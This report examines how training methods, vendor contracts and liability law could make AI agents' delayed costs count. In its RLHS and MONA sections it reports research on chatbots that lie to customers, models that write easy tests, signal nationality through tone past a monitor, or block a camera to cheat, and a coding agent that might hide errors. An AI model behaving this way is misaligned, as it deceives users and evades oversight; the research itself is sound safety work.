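Anthropic expects agents such as its own Claude Code to affect learning more than the chat assistant did. The four developers who handed over all their coding worked most like people who use agents, and they learned little. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of developers who work with AI tools including agents, one developer recalled submitting mostly AI-written code in their first month and being unable to explain its structure when a colleague asked.

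The same study suggests that agents may do less harm to people who already know the work. Two participants typed almost none of their code, but their team's standing instructions made the agent use structures they already knew. They finished as quickly as participants who had written everything by hand.

Whether a lost skill matters also depends on how often someone still needs it. Suppose an agent saves an engineer 5 hours a week, but the engineer is out of practice and now takes 10 hours instead of 6 to fix any fault the agent can't handle. The deployer loses time overall only if there are more than 1.25 such faults a week. A better agent would leave fewer of them, so the deployer could reasonably accept the loss of skill. The engineer might not, because the employer gets the 5 hours, while the engineer has weaker skills when applying for another job.

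## Training agents on later consequences

A deployer that learns about a delayed cost can change how its staff use an agent or buy a different one. The developer can change the agent itself by training it on a reward that includes the cost. The table lists five ways to do this, using the example of patch A, the quick fix that needs 12 hours of repair on day 120.

| Option | How the repair would affect the reward | Main difficulty |
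|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the episode | The agent keeps working on the code past day 120 | Long runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which action mattered |
| Add a terminal value | Training subtracts an estimate of the repair at the merge | The estimate needs data from after the merge |
| Wait for real outcomes | The project reports the repair on day 120 | The reward arrives months late |
| Simulate outcomes | An evaluator sees a predicted repair before scoring the patch | The prediction may be wrong |
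| Have an overseer judge each step | A reviewer marks the messy change down when the agent makes it | The reviewer has to foresee the repair |

A developer can combine these, but none of them helps outsiders unless the reward counts what happens to them.

### True endings and time limits

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls the end of an episode termination if nothing more can follow, as when a robot falls over or a company closes, and truncation if only a time limit stops it. A racing agent whose episode terminates after a set number of laps should plan for exactly that many, but one whose episode is truncated should drive as though the race went on.

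The difference matters because many training methods estimate the value of each state, meaning the return an agent can expect from there on. After each step, they adjust the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target:

- at a true ending, target = r
- at any other step, including one at a time limit, target = r + γ·v(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, and v(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent has reached. Software that treats a time limit as a true ending leaves out v(s′), so it assigns zero value to everything after the limit.

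Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a common mistake. In one of their examples, an agent starts in a safe place where staying earns nothing. It can jump into a trap, which it can never leave. The jump earns 1 point, and the agent then loses 1 point at every later step. If the task really ends after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to jump on the last one. If the limit is only a cut-off, the trap has a value of −1/(1 − γ), or −100 when γ is 0.99. The jump is then worth 1 − 0.99 × 100, or −98, so the agent should never make it. Merging patch A just before the scoring is the same kind of jump.

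Pardo and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earned rewards for moving forward. When the agent knew how many of its 300 steps remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When training added the value of the last state at each time limit, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, from episodes of only 200 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found that the same change significantly improved other simulated walkers.

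The opposite mistake is to add a future value when a company has really gone bankrupt, which credits the agent with profits the company will never make.

Correcting the formula is not enough for a coding agent. The robot's posture at step 200 resembles postures it was in at step 50, so it can learn from earlier experience what usually follows. A coding agent whose episodes all end at the merge has no experience of merged code from which to learn v(s′). Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states, and a developer could likewise start some episodes from code that agents merged months ago. Otherwise people have to set the terminal value by hand, as with the reserve for lost orders in SMB Bench, the simulated produce wholesaler.

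### Longer sessions and real outcomes

Recommender systems provide some evidence that training on longer episodes helps. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trained a recommender on the discounted return of a user's whole session. The recommender had higher estimated long-term utility than systems trained to predict users' actions, and was only modestly worse at predicting those actions. But the estimate depends on a model of how users would have reacted, and most of the costs discussed here take much longer than a session to appear.

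Training on real outcomes avoids the need for such a model. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes that a model learn from what users do after an interaction, such as buying, returning an item or cancelling. Users who give up may still thank the assistant, but they don't buy anything. A return can also reveal a fault that the buyer couldn't have seen earlier. The proposal is untested over long use, and behavioural data has its own biases.

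A developer that waited for day 120 before each round of training could complete only three rounds a year. *ReLiveGym* (2026) avoids the wait by replaying weeks of past events to an agent, which receives a daily record of its earlier commitments and how they turned out. In another version, three agents start together, and the test drops the weaker ones on day 2 and day 7. Dropping agents early saves money, but it could remove one whose decisions would have led to better results later.

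Feedback from users can also arrive late in a conversation and reward the wrong message. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this in a chatbot in public use. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers used these predictions only to help rank candidate responses and did not train directly on them.

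According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix considers true long-term measures too noisy and delayed, so it uses past data to estimate how strongly each kind of viewing correlates with long-term satisfaction. It then gives more weight in training to the kinds with stronger correlations. Like a surrogate index, this works only while the past relationship between early and late results holds.

### Simulated hindsight

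Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that judging single sessions favours responses that feel supportive at the time, even when they lead to worse outcomes later. An evaluator who rates advice before anyone has acted on it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess.

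Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the guess from the outcome. Let U be the user's utility, the discounted sum of the gains and losses that follow a conversation. They define two expected values of U:

- foresight value = the expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = the expected U, given what a separate world model predicts

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next. Here it predicts without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise its own score by skewing the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong.

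Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. In the paper's experiments, the customer's utility is 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, so the expected and actual utility are both 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest set has 8K, the customer buys it expecting a utility of 1 and gets −1. Foresight, which uses the expected utility, therefore rewards the lie, and hindsight, which uses the actual utility, penalises it.

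Liang and colleagues trained chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, predicted the outcomes and gave the feedback. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. When it was shown whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the conversation, satisfaction and utility both rose.

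The researchers then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B shopping assistant on 200 people. Participants chose products, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used returns as a measure of regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
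| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The worse assistant would have scored slightly higher on a test that stopped at the end of the conversation. The gap measured later is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the task was simple. The study covered ten scenarios with requirements written by the researchers, and the outcome was a single fact from a product table. Predicting whether a patch will need repair in four months is far harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of causes. Both chatbots are small and old by current standards, and there seems to be no published test of the method on a frontier model.

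### Practising the last weeks of a quarter

Bansal and colleagues also trained models on the 90-day quarters of SMB Bench. They first tried a daily reward, which scored each morning's onion order against the Fixed Buying Rule's. The daily scores rose, but profit over the 90 days fell. The reward didn't count an onion order's effects on the delivery fees for everything on the same truck, the stock left to age overnight, or the cash available for other products.

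The next experiment trained a model to copy the actions in 44 of the most profitable runs by frontier models. The model became better at predicting the next action, but 17 of 24 test runs ended early because of errors such as malformed commands, and none beat the run it started from. Copying may have failed because the records included the frontier models' actions but not their private reasoning.

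The method that worked better restores a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an old run and has the model, Qwen3.8-27B, finish the quarter four times. A continuation scores R = 1 if it finishes without an error and earns more than the old run did, and 0 otherwise. Each continuation then gets a credit of

(R − average R) / average R

If only one of the four attempts succeeds, it gets +3 and each of the others gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, none gets any credit. All four share the same past and the same future random events, so differences between them come from the model's own choices.

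Rewarding dollars of profit lowered the share of continuations that finished to 69%, compared with 94% for the simple pass/fail reward. A continuation that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made even a poor result look excellent by comparison.

Bansal and colleagues trained a model for only four rounds, then compared it with the untrained model on a business that neither had seen. They gave both models the same instructions.

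| 12 quarters each | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with all accounts protected from the start | 10 | 12 |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The model was already good at recognising the effect of empty shelves, and training hardly changed that, but it did make the model protect customers more consistently. The instructions told both versions to protect every account from the start, a rule that people had worked out from other businesses' records. The result is therefore good evidence that training can help a model keep a commitment, but not that it taught the model to work out why the commitment matters.

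The benefit to profit is uncertain. The average gain was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −$730 to $3,710. On the business used during development, the untrained model earned more than the trained one in the quarters it completed.

Protecting customers was also expensive because the trained model kept too little stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, 90% of it while affordable wholesale offers were available. Training had started on day 60 or later, so the model never practiced making stocking decisions early in the quarter. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting training on earlier days, but then each result would depend on many more decisions.

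### Which action earned the reward

Credit assignment means deciding how much each action contributed to a reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, calls it the main bottleneck in training agents, whose episodes can run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In GRPO, a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt's final reward compares with the average across attempts, so good actions in a failed attempt are penalized along with the mistakes.

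This gets worse quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose a task succeeds only if the first action is right and every later action goes well, and each later action has a 95% chance of going well. With 10 later actions, a correct start leads to success 60% of the time. With 50, the rate falls to 8%. With 100, it is only 0.6%, so the developer would need an average of about 170 attempts with the right first action to see one success. Jiang and colleagues show that the noise in the training signal can grow exponentially with episode length.

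Hindsight Policy Optimization compares the agent's actions with those from runs that eventually succeeded. It groups actions by meaning, so two differently worded searches for the same fact count as evidence about one action. This reportedly reduces noise and makes training more stable. Unlike in RLHS, the hindsight covers only the final reward, so it still misses costs that appear after the episode.

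*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that gives agents credit for partial progress. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and heating it. Under GRPO, which lacks this partial credit, 39% to 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and scored zero, the same as attempts that achieved nothing. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions taken in identical situations got positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others.

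The BEACON method divides each attempt at its milestones. An action k steps before a milestone earns 0.95ᵏ of the milestone's reward, and BEACON compares it only with actions in attempts that reached the same milestone. This prevents a later mistake from canceling all the credit for a good start. On the longest tasks, the smaller model succeeded 92.9% of the time with BEACON, compared with 53.5% with GRPO. This category includes any task whose best solution takes more than seven steps, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that take hundreds.

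BEACON also assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, the rest of the task depends little on how it got there. This assumption often fails when costs are delayed. Patches A and B both reach the milestone of passing the tests, but only one leads to a repair later. The method also gives less credit to earlier actions, so the quicker route gets higher average credit. A developer worried about technical debt would need milestones after the merge, such as completing the next feature without breaking an earlier one.

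*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that credit for a whole episode is coarse, while estimates for single steps are noisy. Its method mixes the two for each decision, based on the probability the model assigned to its own response. The paper reports higher success rates on two benchmarks than the methods used for comparison. Its models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

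### The risk of rewarding distant outcomes

Better credit assignment would make long-horizon training more effective, including at teaching behavior the developer doesn't want. Rewarding an agent for a distant outcome gives it an incentive to avoid later costs, but also to influence how someone later measures them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps together. It can be hard to detect because each step may look harmless, and an early step can weaken a later check.

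MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the one with the highest

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be in the future without seeing what follows. The agent is short-sighted by design, since rewards from later steps don't affect the credit for the current action. It can still learn to avoid delayed costs, but only those the overseer foresees.

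Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its code earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

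In a loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's tight budget favourably but called for careful consideration of an English applicant with identical finances. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

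The loan task included a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions and the model still hid the information, so the penalty may not explain the secrecy. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the last setting, a small grid, the agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole, in view of a camera. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward, which it didn't do with MONA's one-step horizon. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon that allowed this without the cheating.

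An agent trained with MONA can't learn an excellent plan if its overseer fails to recognise the plan's value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just returns the expected test answers. Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, so a long task requires many judgements.

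In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most cheating. That advice needs revisiting as agents improve, although the Qwen Team's screening and monitoring removed most of its coding agents' cheating.

### Judging before or after the outcome

RLHS (Liang and colleagues) and MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) give nearly opposite advice. RLHS recommends that evaluators see the outcome before judging, because an agent can distort their forecasts, while MONA recommends that the overseer judge without seeing it, because an agent can learn to exploit whatever produces the outcome. MONA's discussion of RLHS argues that, for future systems more capable than people, it would be safer to keep judging by foresight and to deal with flattery in other ways.

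The evidence comes from another version of the loan task. In this version, a fixed copy of a model made the loan decision, and its score replaced an overseer's approval of the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to use its tone to signal nationality to the fixed copy, even though training still optimised only one step at a time.

The two experiments differ in what was wrong with the reward. In the television example, the outcome measure was right but the customer's forecast was wrong, so showing the outcome helped. In the loan task, the outcome measure itself rewarded using nationality, so basing approval on the outcome brought the problem back. Showing evaluators the outcome therefore corrects bad forecasts, but when the outcome measure is flawed, it is safer to have an overseer judge the plan in advance, if the overseer can tell a good plan from a bad one.

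A coding agent could face both problems. Penalizing it for recorded repair hours would discourage patch A, which a hurried reviewer might approve. But the agent could reduce those hours by writing code that hides errors, so users never report them. A reviewer who read the change would probably object to the hidden errors but might still miss the original fault.

One compromise is to train the overseer on past outcomes and have it judge new actions before their outcomes are known. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a learned overseer in the camera task. The overseer learned from examples to estimate the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour and the probability that it was part of cheating. Its approval was the difference between the two.

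| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row comes from a short pilot of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes the agent's low success rate to too little training. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little opportunity to learn to cheat at it, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. Longer runs could show whether an agent that learns the task under such an overseer also learns to exploit its mistakes.

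## Keeping later costs with suppliers and deployers by contract

A developer can train an agent to avoid later costs, but it gains little from doing so if its customers pay those costs. A contract can give it a reason by making the supplier pay for failures that appear after delivery. Most suppliers' standard terms leave those costs with the customer.

### What standard terms leave with the customer

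Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The suppliers consistently gave users rights in the output and left them responsible for whether it was correct, safe and lawful. Treude considers this coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent plans and makes changes largely on its own.

The table compares three sets of terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its Claude models, Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) covers the coding agent Devin, and Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover the code editor Cursor.

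| | Claude | Devin | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limit on what the supplier pays | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees, or $100 if that is more |
| Promise that the output is correct | None | None | None |
| Some of the losses excluded altogether | Lost profits, expected savings, lost data | Increased costs, lost profits, lost data | Lost profits and other indirect losses |

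Suppose Devin wrote patch A, which needs 12 hours of repair on day 120. The deployer accepted the patch by merging it, and Cognition disclaims liability for the consequences of accepting output or failing to review it. The engineers' wages for the repair would probably also count as "increased costs". Under Anthropic's terms, the wages might be a direct loss and so fall outside the exclusions, but the customer would still have to show that Anthropic broke a promise, and Anthropic makes no promise about accuracy.

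Delay can weaken a claim further. Anysphere's customers must bring any claim under US federal law within a year of the event that gave rise to it, so the deadline can pass before anyone discovers the fault. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees paid in "the previous 12 months", but the clause doesn't give the date to count back from. If it is the date of the claim, a customer who stopped using Claude more than a year earlier could recover nothing.

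Some suppliers also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the customer. Anthropic's covers intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the output copies someone's work, but not claims that arise from the customer's modifications. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar promise with a similar exception. Neither promise covers a user who loses money through a security hole. OpenAI also makes customers responsible for supervising agents that act on their behalf, and for the agents' actions and any purchases they make.

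Large customers may get better terms, since Cognition and Anysphere let a separately signed agreement override their standard one. Cognition's limits also don't apply to gross negligence or fraud.

### How long a support case stays resolved

Suppliers of customer-support agents often charge for each case the agent resolves, so the definition of a resolved case determines how long a customer's problem has to stay solved before the supplier earns its fee. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its support agent, Fin. Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Customers who don't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer are counted as having exited.

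Intercom therefore earns as much from a customer who gives up as from a satisfied one. In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher confirms that Intercom bills for a frustrated customer who leaves, but not if Fin notices the frustration and passes the case to a person. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The definition has no such rule for a customer who phones instead, disputes the card payment or opens a new conversation. A new conversation could lead to a second fee.

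Other suppliers use different tests. Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI check that the answer was relevant. According to CX Foundation (2026), Salesforce charges $2.00 when the customer says the case is resolved, while Crescendo typically charges $1.50 if the ticket is closed and the customer's satisfaction rose during the conversation. A friendly but wrong answer about a guarantee could pass any of these tests if the customer doesn't notice the mistake until a month later. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists a saved cancellation as an outcome a client may pay for, but a customer the agent persuades to stay may leave the following month.

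A longer wait would catch more mistakes, but cancelling the fee covers only a small part of what those mistakes cost. If a wrong answer costs the deployer $40, a $0.99 refund covers about 2.5% of that.

Cognition promises much larger sums. *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) describes its guarantee for large customers. A program assesses whether each completed Devin session produced useful output and estimates how many hours an engineer would have needed to produce it. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition converts those hours into money. If they are worth less than the customer's usage of Devin, Cognition makes up the difference in credits, up to $10 million.

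The program treats a session as unproductive if its proposed changes were never merged, but Wu mentions no deduction for repairs after a merge. Patch A would count in full. If Devin later did the 12-hour repair, that session could add another 12 hours of apparent value. The hasty patch might therefore help Cognition meet its guarantee more than the careful one. Cognition could fix this by subtracting repairs of Devin's own faults, many of which would be known by the end of the year.

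### When a precaution pays

A supplier has a financial reason to take a precaution only if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × R

Here c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of failure without and with it, and R is the part of the loss that the supplier bears. The same condition applies to a deployer deciding whether to take a precaution of its own.

Suppose extra checks on an agent's work cost $20,000 and cut the chance of a $500,000 failure from 8% to 2%. They save an average of $30,000 (0.06 × $500,000), so they are worth doing. But the supplier will run them only if it receives enough of that saving.

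| What the supplier owes | Expected saving to the supplier | Runs the checks? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $30,000 | Yes |
| At most $100,000 | $6,000 | No |
| At most $350,000 | $21,000 | Yes |
| The whole loss, if it appears within 90 days (a quarter of failures) | $7,500 | No |
| At most $100,000, if it appears within 90 days | $1,500 | No |

The cap has to exceed $20,000/0.06, or about $333,000. If the cap is 12 months' fees, the customer must pay more than $333,000 in fees in a year, and the terms must not exclude the loss for some other reason. A warranty with no cap would have to cover more than two-thirds of the failures.

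Lost business also counts towards R. If a failure would cost the supplier a renewal worth $250,000 in profit, it stands to lose $350,000 even with a $100,000 cap, which is enough to justify the checks. But the supplier loses the renewal only if the customer realises that the agent caused the failure, and it loses other buyers only if they hear about it. Cognition's agreement forbids customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about its services.

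A deployer that can verify the checks doesn't need to make the supplier liable. It can pay the $20,000 itself and still be $10,000 better off. Liability is more useful for precautions the deployer can't observe, such as a developer's care in training the model.

If the supplier pays for everything, the deployer has less reason to be careful. Suppose the remaining 2% chance of failure comes from faults that only the deployer can catch, by monitoring the running software. Monitoring costs $4,000 and saves $10,000 on average. If the contract splits every loss in the same proportion, no split gives both parties enough reason to act, because the supplier must bear more than two-thirds of the losses to make its checks worthwhile and the deployer must bear more than 40% to make its monitoring worthwhile.

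Deployers decide where an agent works and who reviews it, which is a good reason to limit suppliers' liability but doesn't justify leaving deployers with nearly all the costs. A better contract would make the supplier pay for faults that its checks should have caught and the deployer pay for the rest. Both would then have enough reason to act, if they could agree on what caused each failure.

### Warranties and holdbacks

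A warranty is a promise to repair, or pay for, faults that appear within a set period. New homes in Britain typically come with a ten-year warranty under which the builder repairs faults in the first two years and an insurer covers major structural faults for the next eight. The second period is long because structural faults can take years to appear.

Software warranties also need to last long enough to cover the delay before a fix. Fixes to agents' merged code often come within a week, so even a short warranty would cover many ordinary bugs. But a 90-day warranty would end a month before patch A was repaired.

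A holdback is part of a payment that the customer keeps until a set period has passed without a specified failure. The customer has to enforce a warranty, but with a holdback it already has the money. In construction, where this is called retention, clients commonly keep 3% to 5% of each payment, release half when the building is finished and pay the rest after a period for finding defects, often a year. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, describes retention as protection for clients in case the contractor doesn't repair defects.

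A 5% holdback would reach the $333,000 needed to make the supplier run its checks only if the contract price were at least about $6.7 million. For a smaller contract, the deployer would have to hold back a much larger share or combine the holdback with a warranty.

The UK plans to ban retention in construction. According to Fenwick Elliott's *Retentions to be banned*, the government wants to stop small firms losing retained money when a client becomes insolvent or doesn't pay. The law firm Knights notes that main contractors often impose similar terms on their subcontractors, so the smallest firms can be left waiting for money that depends on companies they have no contract with. Wright (2026) reports that 87% of respondents to the government's consultation wanted reform.

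The ban is part of the Commercial Payments Bill, which was not yet law at the end of September 2026. By then the bill had completed its report stage in the House of Lords, and its third reading there was due on 20 October, according to *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights* (Salvador, 2026). The law firm BCLP reports that most respondents favoured a transition of 12 to 24 months, and the government plans further consultation on concerns about building quality.

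The UK's experience is better evidence of what retention costs suppliers than of whether it improves buildings. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Retentions Ban Leaves Construction Facing A Risk Gap* warn that, without retention, developers may struggle to get as much protection from alternatives such as performance bonds, in which a bank or insurer promises to pay if the contractor fails.

The retention ban applies only to construction contracts, but the bill would also limit payment terms to 60 days in many other business contracts, with exemptions. A UK deployer that wanted to withhold part of a software supplier's fee until day 120 would need to check whether the law treated this as late payment.

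Holding back payment can also shut out small software suppliers. Suppose a deployer holds back $333,000 for a year. A large supplier that borrows at 5% pays about $17,000 in interest to replace the cash, while a small one that borrows at 15% pays about $50,000. If the deployer also borrows at 5%, keeping the money saves it about $17,000, which offsets the large supplier's cost. With the small supplier, the two firms together lose about $33,000, more than three times the $10,000 net gain from the checks. The deployer would do better to hire the large supplier or pay for the checks directly.

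### Escrow, deferred pay and recovery

In escrow, a third party holds the money until an agreed condition is met. Before choosing to ban retentions, the UK government considered protecting them this way, for example in a separate bank account. That would stop a client from spending the money or losing it in insolvency. But the supplier would still go without the cash, and the two sides could still disagree about whether a fault justified withholding it.

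The EU's Capital Requirements Directive generally requires banks to defer at least 40% of major risk-takers' bonuses for at least four to five years. Banks must also be able to cancel or recover bonuses if the results turn out badly. UK regulators shortened the deferral periods for senior bankers in October 2025. Regulators introduced these rules alongside stricter capital requirements after the 2008 financial crisis, so the effect of deferral is hard to isolate.

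A deployer could apply the same idea to its own managers. If a manager earns a bonus for the number of changes merged, the firm could hold back part of it for a year and reduce that part for each repair. This would help where another team pays the wages for repairs. It works less well for rare losses, because Foster and Young proved that an unskilled fund manager can imitate a skilled one for years.

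Recovering pay after the fact avoids tying up cash. Under US rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a company listed on a stock exchange that has to correct its accounts must recover excess incentive pay from the previous three years, even from executives who weren't at fault. The trigger is clear but narrow, since a terrible loan that a bank recorded correctly wouldn't set it off. Intercom also uses a clear trigger, cancelling its charge when the customer returns to the conversation.

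A customer can also recover only what the supplier is able to pay. A small supplier may have spent the money or closed by the time the failure appears. Cognition pays its guarantee in usage credits, which have little value to a customer that wants to stop using Devin.

### People outside the contract

None of these arrangements automatically helps the volunteers who have to repair patch A in an open-source project. Cognition's agreement expressly denies rights to anyone who isn't a party to it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes lawyers who point out that an agreement between a supplier and a deployer doesn't bind consumers or regulators. If a support agent misleads a customer, the customer can still complain to the deployer, whatever the deployer agreed with its supplier.

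A contract between a deployer and its supplier can make outsiders worse off. If the deployer pays the supplier for every change that a project accepts, the supplier gains from sending more changes to volunteers. A project could respond by accepting changes only from contributors who agree to repair them for six months. The project would then be a party to a contract, but that contract would be hard to enforce against an anonymous contributor. Few volunteers would also want to spend their free time pursuing a company over 12 hours of work.

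Lost skills are a further problem because nobody can price them reliably. A deployer could still pay for a precaution, such as regular unaided practice, or make part of the supplier's fee depend on how well the deployer's staff perform in a test without the agent. Paying for practice is probably simpler, because a test would have to come late enough to detect a loss, and the staff would need some protection from being judged by it.

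### Tracing a failure to an agent's action

Disputes over cause are especially likely in software because other people keep changing the code. If a warranty copied the exception for modified output in Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities, a supplier could try to avoid paying once someone edited the patch. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that such edits are common.

A fairer rule would exclude only failures that the later edit caused. To apply it, the two sides need records from before and after the merge.

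| Question | Record that can help answer it |
|---|---|
| Which agent wrote the code? | Model and software versions; identifier of the change |
| What did the deployer ask for? | Instructions, limits and files available to the agent |
| What did the agent do and check? | Log of every action; tests run and their results |
| Who accepted the work? | Reviewer's name, comments and date of the merge |
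| Who changed it later? | Full version history, including changes by other agents |
| What did the failure cost? | Dated failure report; repair hours; losses before the repair |

Some suppliers already collect much of this. The program behind Cognition's guarantee can read the customer's instructions, the proposed change and every action Devin took.

With a full version history, engineers can write a test that reproduces the failure and run it on successive versions of the code to find the first that fails. If the test passes just before the agent's patch and fails just after it, later edits didn't create the fault.

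This method can identify the wrong change when two changes together cause a fault. In the parse_crontab example from SWE-Maintain, the agent left names undefined, which caused a failure only once newer code relied on them, so the search would identify the newer code as the cause. The contract should therefore name someone, such as an independent engineer, to decide cases where both changes contributed.

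For support agents, the deployer needs to link each answer to later calls, refunds and card disputes, including those outside the original conversation. For trading agents, the deployer needs the orders and open positions as well as the returns.

The deployer should keep its own copies of these records for at least as long as it can make a claim. Anysphere's terms allow it to delete a customer's data when the service ends, which may be well before a fault appears.

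## Assigning later costs by liability law and insurance

A contract can make a supplier pay for late failures, but usually only the customer can enforce it. Liability law also lets people outside the contract claim compensation, and insurance makes it more likely that there is money to pay them. Delay weakens both, because records disappear, deadlines for claims pass and firms close between an agent's action and the harm.

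### What a claimant has to show

Someone who sues another party over a loss generally has to show that the party had a legal duty to prevent it, that a breach of that duty or a defect in a product caused it, that the law compensates that kind of loss, and that there is still time to sue.

The volunteers who spend 12 hours repairing patch A, the quick fix that a deployer's agent sent to their open-source project, would probably get no compensation under liability law. The project's version history can show what caused the problem, and day 120 is well within any ordinary deadline for suing, but a contributor probably has no legal duty to send a project code that is easy to maintain. The volunteers' time is also at best a pure economic loss, meaning one that doesn't follow from injury or property damage, and courts in many countries compensate such losses outside contracts only in limited situations.

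### The EU's new product liability rules

Liability is easier to establish where the law doesn't require proof of carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. According to the published text reproduced by Lexaris, it covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive.

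The new Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on a supplier's servers, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. No contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so the caps in suppliers' standard terms have no effect on these claims.

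The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but in five situations the court must presume part of the case unless the defendant disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
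| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last situation is the most useful for claims about AI. Under the recitals, which set out the law's purpose, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

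Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They can't use this defense if the defect came from an update within their control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can update the product, so a developer that runs an agent on its own servers remains responsible for later versions.

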